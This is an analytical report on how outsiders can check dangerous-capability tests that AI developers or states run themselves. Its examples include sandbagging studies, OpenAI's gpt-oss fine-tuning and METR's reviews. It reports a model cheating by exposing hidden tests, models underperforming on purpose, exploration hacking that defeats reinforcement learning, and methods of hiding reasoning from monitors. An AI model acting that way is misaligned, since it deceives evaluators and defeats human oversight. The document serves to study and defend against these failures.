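The March study found that success at hacking rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. Going from 45 million to 50 million tokens would add only about 0.8 points. A host that plotted the score against tokens on a linear scale could therefore point to a line that looked almost flat, even though doubling the budget again would add about 5.4 points.

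McFadyen and colleagues avoid this trap by taking the gain over the last doubling and scaling it up to a tenfold increase:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀(2),

where B is the largest budget tested and y is the score. They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1 percentage point. AISI's illustrative model would have a g of about 18 at 50 million tokens.

By this measure, all ten models that took AISI's set of short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. All six models tested on TerminalBench, where models work through a computer's command line, were still improving at 10 million. Going from 7.3 million tokens, the longest usual budget, to 10 million added just 1.3 points on TerminalBench, which could easily be mistaken for levelling off. HealthBench was the clear case of levelling off, with all six models flat within the usual 16,000 tokens.

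Even a real plateau applies only to the set-up that produced it. In ARC Prize's results for the Standard harness, going from medium to high reasoning effort added 16.2 points, and the last two steps added 4.5 and 3.4. A careful tester might have concluded that Astra would never score above the sixties, but with the other harness it was already near 100%. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits, caps on the number of turns and poor handling of a model's memory can all produce such false ceilings. They found a milder case on HealthBench, where longer budgets had no effect, but a few extra submissions raised the share of answers above a fixed mark by about 14 points.

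Observers can therefore show that a test stopped too early much more easily than they can show that it went far enough. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the test stopped too early. If scores have levelled off, that is decent evidence that the test went far enough, provided the testers have varied the harness, the number of attempts and the training as well as the tokens, and each has stopped helping. However, the host chooses which of these to vary.

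Budgets also go out of date, so one that was ample for one year's models could hide a good part of what the next year's models can do. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. AISI estimates that the trend in hacking horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

### Cheating and the scoring rule

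After a model finishes, the testers must decide which runs count. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, faced an extreme case of this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, because the model often cheated. In some runs it put code in a trial submission to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested on the same harness.

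Under METR's standard rule, which counts a cheating attempt as a failure, the time horizon at a 50% success rate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on the general trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

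If a trigger were set at 24 hours, the choice of rule would decide the outcome, and the host could defend the strict rule as normal practice. The strict rule may be wrong for some dangers, because a model that breaks into the testers' files to find the answer has shown some skill at breaking in, even though it failed at programming. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a host could influence how many runs fail.

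Observers are better placed to deal with scoring than with elicitation, because the two sides can write the scoring rule into the agreement before anyone sees a result, and the observers can ask for the score under each alternative rule. The difficulty is noticing the cheating, which requires someone to read the record of what the model did.

### Password-locked models

The work above concerns capability that poor testing failed to bring out. To study capability that a model holds back, researchers need a model whose hidden capability they already know. They usually make a *password-locked model*, which they train to perform badly unless a certain string of text appears in the request. They can measure the model's full performance by including the password, and then test whether some method brings out the same performance without it.

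*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) applied this approach to elicitation. Further training on good worked answers nearly restored the models' full performance, and training on worse answers still helped somewhat. *Reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well, also largely succeeded.

Hofstätter and colleagues then compared several techniques on locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tried putting worked examples in the prompt, training the model to stop refusing requests, and fine-tuning it on correct answers. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods involving fine-tuning were generally the most effective. This is awkward for a host-run test because fine-tuning requires the weights, and observers cannot see it unless the host chooses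 to show them.

In both studies the researchers knew there was something to find. Observers would not know that, and they would also have to assess honest models.

### The auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used a contest to test this. The researchers came from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and picked the tests. Two of the models sandbagged, and each had to do at least 10 percentage points better on at least one test when given its password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

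In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train them. The red team named the models after trees, and the table gives the blue team's final estimate of the chance that each was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
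|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a weak model made to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team classified only Oak correctly. The team suspected all three honest models and said it was confident that only Cedar was fit for release. Once it could train the models, it got Cedar and Maple right but wrongly changed its mind about Oak, so it classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues note that the team probably exaggerated its estimates, because the rules required an estimate of at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for an honest one.

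Cedar had learned to answer as a real but weaker model would, so its mistakes looked ordinary. Varying the prompt didn't help much either. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, but honest models sometimes improved as much as sandbagging ones, and different models improved with different prompts.

Yew is perhaps the most worrying case for observers. It was a copy, padded to look larger, of the small model that the blue team was using as a trusted reference. The team expected something more capable and read Yew's clumsy repetitions as a sign of deceit. A foreign government that believes its rival is ahead could make the same mistake about an honest host.

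The earlier deterrence condition depends on the rate of catching the guilty minus the rate of accusing the innocent. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, but it accused all three innocent models in the first phase and two of the three in the second, so the difference was negative both times. Five models and one team are far too few to estimate a rate, and the experiment tested for sandbagging by models, not weak effort by testers. Still, a penalty based on judgements of this quality would have fallen on the honest at a higher rate than on the guilty.

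The red team tried hard to win, which most developers would not do. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours, with no false positives. But the blue team had the models' weights and could change any input, while observers of a host-run test could do neither.

### Looking inside the model

The best evidence in the first phase came from *probes*, simple detectors trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity, here those associated with dishonesty. The probes gave raised readings for Cedar on many tests, but the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act, partly because some harmless quirks also set them off. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which probes performed differently from model to model and carried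 over poorly between types of deception.

Another approach is to add random noise to the weights. This should make an honest model worse, but it may disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model hold back, and so improve its score. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that this effect was a reliable sign of sandbagging across a variety of models and tests. Taylor and colleagues found a much weaker effect in their own tests. The best score under noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score for sandbagging models and 1.04 times for the others, with a lot of overlap. For models that had only been told to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2. Jang and colleagues could use noise to detect models that had learned to hold back during training. The method seems to work on some kinds of sandbagging and not on others, so a score that fails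 to improve would not show that a model is honest.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a more precise method, which finds the few internal circuits responsible for sandbagging and resets them to their values in an honest reference model. In the models studied, this restored as much capability as fine-tuning, without any training. The paper does not settle where an honest reference would come from outside the laboratory. In a host-run test, the host might well have the same model from before anyone trained it to fail, but would be the party least likely to offer it.

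All of these methods require access to the weights or to the model's internal activity, which the host has reason to refuse. Observers could ask the host's engineers to run the detector, but then they would depend on the host for evidence of its own cheating.

### Restoring a capability and proving that someone hid it

In one encouraging result from the auditing game, training on a single correct transcript per test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on the tests where they had been holding back. For each test, the blue team took a transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem correctly, trained the suspected model on it many times over, and kept the version that scored best. The method worked both in the blue team's own runs and in checks after the game. Cedar scored higher than it did with its password.

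Honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a test of graduate-level science, and the blue team still believed Baobab was sandbagging on that test. The trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, but only because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves from the example.

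An improvement after training has at least three possible explanations. The model may have been sandbagging, earlier testers may have failed to draw out its full ability, or the training may have taught it something. The size of the gain does not reliably show which explanation is right. Training raised Oak's score on hacking exercises by about 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13.

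An evaluator who only wants to measure capability can ignore these distinctions and train every model, without deciding which are dishonest, to make sure that none scores below what it can do. To prove sandbagging, an evaluator must also avoid accusing honest models, which requires knowing how much an honest model would have improved under the same training. Evaluators rarely have an honest copy for comparison. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is a shortfall from a capability that may itself be unknown.

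That study instead tests whether a model changes its behaviour when it has a motive. The model gets the same task twice, once plain and once with a warning that this is a dangerous-capability test and that developers will modify versions that score too high. A lower score with the warning would suggest that the model will sandbag when given a reason, but would not prove that it had done so in an earlier test. The comparison could also miss a model that a host has trained to fail, since it might fail both times.

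For a capability trigger, restoring the model's performance is mostly enough. The duties depend on C, the best score anyone could get out of the model, and good training brings S closer to C whatever the reason for the shortfall. The parties could agree to train first and leave the question of blame aside. They would then be unable to penalize cheating, which still requires proof, but an agreement that needs no proof of intent is much less exposed to mistakes like the one about Yew.

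### When nobody has a correct answer to train on

Training a model on a demonstration requires a correct one, which is easy to get for a hacking exercise with a known solution. A correct demonstration may not exist for a dangerous task that no human or model has yet done. When a dangerous task has been demonstrated, as with a method for making a virus more dangerous, the observers' government may refuse to show the demonstration to the host.

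Testers can try training a model on a different task to see if the improvement carries over. Training Cedar on one example from the science test raised its score on hacking exercises by 17 percentage points. Training Oak, which held back only on hacking, on reasoning tasks improved its reasoning by 7 points but didn't improve its hacking. A host that wanted to hide one skill would presumably want a model like Oak. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't help with either, although it had worked in earlier studies. Taylor and colleagues suggest that those studies used training material much closer to the tests.

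If testers cannot show the model a good answer but can recognise one, they can use reinforcement learning. For example, the model might make eight attempts at each question, with training strengthening the attempts that did better than the group's average. The model can learn from a single success, but if all eight attempts fail equally, none is better than the average and it learns nothing. A model that succeeds one time in ten will have at least one success in 57% of these groups. A model that succeeds one time in ten thousand will have one in only about one group in 1,250, so training will barely change it.

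A model could exploit this by almost never producing its best work, which Jang and colleagues call *exploration hacking*. They trained models to underperform deliberately on biology or AI-research tasks, then tried to recover the skill with reinforcement learning. The biology set-up was based on OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of its gpt-oss models. Reinforcement learning failed to recover the skill, while the models kept their performance on related tasks. Someone watching the training would see a score that never rises, just as they would if the model lacked the skill. Fine-tuning on harmless worked examples quickly restored the skill, and monitors that read the models' reasoning or watched their actions could detect these particular models.

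Jang and colleagues also asked whether today's leading models might hold back unprompted. Some reasoned explicitly about doing so when they had enough information about their training. They seemed able to think of the strategy but less inclined to carry it out.

Testers who can neither show a good answer nor reliably recognise one are in the hardest position. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studied this case by training sandbagging models with supervisors too weak to check the work fully. A combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reliably brought out the hidden performance in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. This extends the encouraging result from the auditing game to tasks without perfect demonstrations, but under easy conditions. The Decoder pointed out that the tasks were short and single-step, and that the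 planted sandbagging may have been shallower than anything a model would develop by itself. The method also works only as long as the model cannot tell training from real use, and an official test under a treaty, with its own questions and procedures, may be rather easy to recognise.

### Testers who want to succeed

In all of these experiments, the researchers induced the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. Both of their sandbagging models were derived from Llama 3.3 70B. Their red team reasonably represents a host that trains its model to fail. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* does not try to model developers who deliberately hide a capability from auditors, and it notes that such developers might also make the model resistant to fine-tuning.

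A larger gap is that the people doing the elicitation in all these studies wanted to bring out the capability, or at least to get the right answer, and nobody paid them to fail. An experiment on the host's problem would give the same model to several human teams, reward some for a high score and others for a low score that looked like an honest effort, and ask observers to tell the two groups apart. None of the studies above does this, so they don't measure c, the chance that observers catch slack testers.

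The auditing game gives some idea of how hard it would be to tell deliberate weak effort from an honest failure. One training run on the hacking exercises would have raised Oak's score by 35 points and probably exposed it. The blue team was trying to win, but it never did that run because it had not had time to set up training for tasks that use tools. A team that wanted to miss Oak could have skipped the same run and given the same explanation.

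## Company-run tests reviewed by outsiders

AI companies test their own models for dangerous capabilities, and since 2025 some have let outsiders review their methods. These reviews are the closest real parallel to a host-run test. The company keeps the model, runs the test and usually prefers a low score, while the reviewers read documents and ask questions. The comparison is loose because the company picks its own reviewers and no treaty depends on their findings.

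### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model as *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI cannot withdraw such a model or add safeguards later, so before the release it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. OpenAI's safety rules define a "High" capability level, which in biology means giving a novice real help in making a known biological threat. This level worked much like a capability trigger here, since OpenAI would have struggled to justify releasing a model that attackers could raise to it. OpenAI had recently treated another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

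Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call OpenAI's method *malicious fine-tuning*. They imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They took a near-final version of that model and trained it further with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software. Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero.

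For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal collections. Early experiments showed that the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had another of its models, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

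Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others, and it fell short of experts at finding protocol errors. It barely improved at hacking, and no model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Worked examples, repeated sampling and letting the model choose among several next steps added no more than four percentage points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

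OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it stood to gain from a low score, as a host would. But it knew that anyone with enough chips could repeat the fine-tuning after the release and embarrass the company, which raises c, the chance that somebody catches slack testing. This check doesn't apply to a host that keeps its model secret.

### What METR saw and what it asked for

METR and other outside reviewers began their review before OpenAI had finished the work on gpt-oss. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The draft's results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a different OpenAI model that had been through malicious fine-tuning. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. METR later judged the finished work from the published paper and OpenAI's account of what it had changed.

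OpenAI also decided which recommendations it would consider. Each had to improve the elicitation or add tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. The deadline excluded better methods that would take longer to set up. Within these limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Adopted, by METR's count |
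|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

Several of METR's requests concerned ProtocolQA, the test of finding protocol errors. The older o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on it might well decide whether OpenAI rated the model High. METR asked for training data closer to this test and for checks that the test itself was sound. OpenAI added training data containing deliberate errors, corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance, and ran every model again. METR also asked OpenAI to separate refusals from failures caused by lack of skill, to show how scores changed with more computing power during the test, and to state what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

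OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be METR's urgent request for clear criteria for High, which METR counted as only partly addressed.

OpenAI gave METR its reasons for declining the others, but in the model card it published reasons for only three rejected recommendations across all outside reviewers. The first was to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little more from full reruns. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI thought that would leave a major gap. The third was to run a comparison to show how far open models could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI said the comparison would show little because its closed models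 already answered almost all of the harmless stand-in questions.

The first of these replies would cause the most trouble in a treaty test. OpenAI may have been right that more attempts would add little, and its own hacking experiments support this. But a host that wanted a low score could give the same reply, and observers could check it only by seeing the reruns.

METR never learned what threshold a model had to reach to be rated High. OpenAI first described a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the numbers, the reasoning or the procedure for setting them in advance. Outsiders therefore could not tell how far below High the model had scored. An international agreement could avoid this particular problem, because its parties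 would have to negotiate the threshold.

METR said only that it believed OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations. It did not assess the model's overall capability or whether OpenAI should release it, and OpenAI had not asked it to consider attackers richer than the hypothetical one. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but at OpenAI's request METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. Changes between drafts are some of the best evidence of how a company responds to criticism, so the removal made OpenAI's effort harder to judge.

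### OpenAI's case for review over independent testing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company asked outsiders to review this work instead of repeating it. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skills for worst-case fine-tuning. An independent team would probably have produced a weaker attack, and a low score from it would have been little evidence about the worst case. OpenAI thought it more productive for outsiders to look for gaps in its methods and evidence. It supports independent testing in other cases, and it gave outside groups early versions of GPT-5, some with fewer safeguards.

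OpenAI's argument is convincing for a small nonprofit. The reviewers improved the test in a few weeks without spending much on chips. But the argument assumes that the company wants to find the worst case, and that the main danger is an oversight that outsiders might catch. If the company is holding back, its better infrastructure no longer helps the reviewers.

OpenAI pays its outside assessors or subsidises their use of its models, though some decline the money. It says payment never depends on the result, but its standard contract requires assessors to get its written approval before they publish.

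### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic has gone further in showing reviewers its evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of autonomously taking harmful actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe. The report was not a dangerous-capability test like OpenAI's, but its argument depended partly on Claude Opus 4 being unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. If weak elicitation had made the model look less capable than it was, the argument would have been weaker.

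METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a more thorough review than the gpt-oss one. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's own thresholds. It also gave Anthropic a list of statements to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to bring out roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. A third was that Anthropic knew of no capability that could be reached only through tools or methods it had withheld from METR. METR could not publish the answers, but observers of a host-run test could ask the host to confirm or deny almost the same statements.

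METR then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

METR's follow-up questions uncovered a mistake. Anthropic first said it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep unwelcome thoughts out of its reasoning, where a reviewer might find them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not directly verify some other answers, including estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. The review caught the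 mistake because Anthropic was willing to investigate its own first answer, which a company with something to hide could have just repeated.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but criticised several arguments for it. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably do hour-long programming tasks in a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes the most common answer from a thousand attempts. Anthropic had published no results from such set-ups. METR doubted this would create much risk, because the set-ups would be costly and impractical and the tasks still fairly easy.

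METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) made a sharper criticism about a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. It objected that Anthropic gave very limited evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Three first said that, with better tools, the model could likely replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher in that time, even with better tools. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on the five employees. It recommended more rigorous tests, which it thought were still feasible to build.

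METR found weak elicitation in other tests too. Anthropic had not used strong methods such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning when it tested whether the model could hide its reasoning. In another test, the model had to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic called the score an approximate upper bound under maximal elicitation, but METR expected that further training could raise it. Anthropic told METR privately that flaws in these experiments had probably made the score too high. In a third test, on whether a model can misbehave so rarely that testers never see it, Anthropic openly described the model as "clearly under-elicited" and said it had little confidence in the results. It left the score out of the report and told METR privately that the score was low.

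Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but without the score or a comparison with stronger elicitation, readers could not estimate the shortfall. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also could not say how much more someone might get out of gpt-oss with better tools, larger training sets or further *pre-training*, the initial training on huge amounts of text.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR and revised its report, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That evidence is unrelated to the quality of Anthropic's tests, and observers would not have it for an unreleased model.

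### What transcripts reveal about effort

Run transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did during a test, are the most direct evidence of effort that the companies have shared. Reviewers can use them to distinguish several kinds of failure that produce the same score.

Refusals are the easiest form of weak effort to spot. On one set of questions about making biological weapons, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it declined to answer. An observer who saw only that score could have concluded that the model didn't know the answers. After OpenAI trained away the refusals, the model scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

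Transcripts also show failures with tools and time. In the hacking exercises, Wallace and colleagues saw the fine-tuned model misunderstand time limits, waste time on slow commands, mishandle its tools, abandon promising approaches and guess. It never tried the web browser in 74% of runs, and browsing helped only 4% of the time. Reading through attempts also led OpenAI to discover later that a harness was discarding its model's reasoning. Readers can also see when a run stops exactly at its token cap.

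Observers could use such a reading to estimate a rough ceiling on the model's score. They would count the exercises it solved plus those it might have solved without an avoidable failure, meaning a refusal, a broken tool, an early stop or an exhausted budget. If the total reaches the trigger, the low score should not count until the testers have fixed the faults and tested again. The invented model from earlier solved 7 of 20 exercises before fine-tuning. If transcripts showed avoidable failures on two more, its ceiling would be 9, just below the trigger of 10.

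Fine-tuning then raised that model's score to 13. The earlier transcripts were accurate, but the ceiling was wrong because it applied only to the method the testers had used. Transcripts cannot show how a model would have performed after training it never received. Likewise, transcripts of the gpt-oss runs could not show whether a system that divides work among several copies of the model would have solved more, although Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such systems helped.

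An early stop can also be interpreted in different ways. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures they saw to the model's limited general ability to work independently, and thought more hacking practice would not fix them. That is plausible, since the model had already had extensive general training. A critic could answer that better software might manage the time limits for the model, and it would take another run to find out.

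Observers would need transcripts of every official run, since a host could easily pick a few that show an earnest team and a struggling model. The transcripts would also need to come from the right model, unlike METR's o4-mini transcripts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026, the leading American companies have promised outsiders much deeper access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that evaluators still have less power than the companies and no uniform rules.

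Anthropic moved first, giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors in mid-October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic could veto METR's findings in the March review of Opus 4.6 but no longer can. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, still needs approval to publish.

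This access could help answer the question that transcripts leave open. Someone who works beside the company's engineers can learn which methods they use to get good results from a model, and can ask why the official test left one out. But six people can't check everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects such a small team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. He also pointed out that large banks, whose resident examiners Anthropic cites as a model, get whole teams of them.

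The reviewers' independence is also a concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two firms already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against giving this role to firms with other significant business at an AI company.

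OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models might secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training, and Goodfire will study the models' internal activity. OpenAI says assessors can see material such as source code, training data and unfinished models where an assessment needs it.

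thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. The assessors are there for short projects, have no access to the company's internal chat, and can talk only to certain staff. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. None of the four projects will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

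Staff contact with outside evaluators has already caused a dispute at OpenAI. The company dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to outside assessors.

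Most of these projects test whether models misbehave or whether safeguards work, not whether a company tried hard enough to measure a dangerous skill. But they have shown that outsiders can find weaknesses when a company lets them work on its systems. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A team with similar freedom to try its own elicitation methods could check a low score much better than a team that only reads documents.

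### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) applies the idea of deep access to rival states. The commentary proposes *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies to enforce a slowdown, such as a ban on AI systems that develop their successors unsupervised. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing jobs, but not change anything. They could also visit data centres, question employees, and have AI systems search the records for possible violations.

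The argument for the proposal is that it needs no new technology. AI companies already keep detailed records, and many record employees' screens and keystrokes, so giving inspectors access could be fairly simple. One objection is that inspectors would steal trade secrets, but AI Frontiers argues that these leak anyway, through departing staff, published research, spies and hackers. Governments could look for secret projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the computing power that visible projects declare, using satellite images and electricity use as further evidence.

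The proposal is fairly convincing for the violations it was designed to catch, such as a forbidden training run, which uses many chips for a long time and involves people who discuss it. Under-elicitation leaves no such traces, and it could also undermine one of the suggested rules. Inspectors would limit further training by measuring how much it improved a model, so a company could make the improvement look small by testing the improved model badly.

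Reading everything would still help outsiders detect private rehearsals. If engineers had tested the model at full effort before the observers came, they might have left job records, saved results and messages about the score. Inspection that reliably exposed rehearsals would lower the catch rate needed for deterrence. But testing a model takes far less computing power than building one, so a count of the world's chips would not reveal a rehearsal in a government building. The host may not need a rehearsal if its engineers know from daily work what the model can do.

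Suppose the host never writes its intent down. An official tells the head of the company, in person, that a high score would be unwelcome. The head gives the test to a conscientious but inexperienced team, sets a short deadline, and chooses a plain harness, saying that it makes results comparable. The team knows nothing of the conversation and works as hard as it can, so every message and interview the inspectors review points to a sincere effort. Only the official and the head know that the effort was deliberately weak, and neither has a reason to tell the inspectors.

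Inspectors could still compare the official test with the rest of the company's work. If the code shows that product engineers use a harness that preserves the model's reasoning but the test team used one that discards it, inspectors can ask for another run without proving why the test team did so. This works best for skills the company also wants to sell, such as programming, because its engineers will have built good methods for them. The comparison is least useful for a skill like growing a virus, because the company may have no better method for inspectors to find, and a host could prevent one from being developed by never hiring the necessary specialists.

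### When the reviewer comes from a rival state

A rival government would be more independent than any reviewer a company has chosen so far. It would not rely on the host for money or future invitations, and a treaty could give it rights that a company cannot take back. A rival with its own advanced AI companies would also have the equipment and skills to do the fine-tuning itself. That would remove OpenAI's practical reason for preferring review, leaving only the host's wish to protect its secrets as a reason for review.

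Anthropic withholds the design of its models even from METR, partly because, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported, evaluators may also work for other companies. A host government would want much more strongly to keep such details from foreign inspectors, who would certainly report to their own government. The argument that secrets leak anyway is unlikely to persuade a host, because a spy gets only partial and uncertain information, which is worth much less than permission to read the whole code base. By granting that permission, a government would give up many of the methods that host-run testing exists to protect.

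Rival observers would also have less reason to help. METR improved the gpt-oss test by telling OpenAI what kind of training data to add. If Chinese observers did the same for an American model, or American observers for a Chinese one, they would give their rival a better way to bring out a dangerous skill. They would probably keep their best suggestions to themselves, and the host would prefer not to hear them.

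The two sides also could not rely on good faith, as METR did when it accepted some answers it could not verify. A rival that did the same would invite cheating, but if it treated every unverifiable answer as a lie, it would end up accusing honest hosts. Private interviews could in principle help settle such doubts, but employees who speak too freely to a foreign government's inspectors could be charged with espionage, a more serious risk than the job loss they might face for speaking too freely to METR.

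## Arms-control tests run by the host with foreigners present

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its nuclear weapon tests. The host supplied the bomb, dug the hole and set off the explosion. The visitors came to measure the *yield*, the energy the explosion released, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). These tests are probably the closest precedent between rival states for a host-run AI test, and they led to inspection rules that both sides accepted.

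### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), better known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to test weapons above 150 kilotons after March 1976. Each side would monitor the other's tests from outside its territory, mostly by measuring seismic waves at distant stations. Analysts can estimate an explosion's yield from the strength of these waves if they know how the rock carries them.

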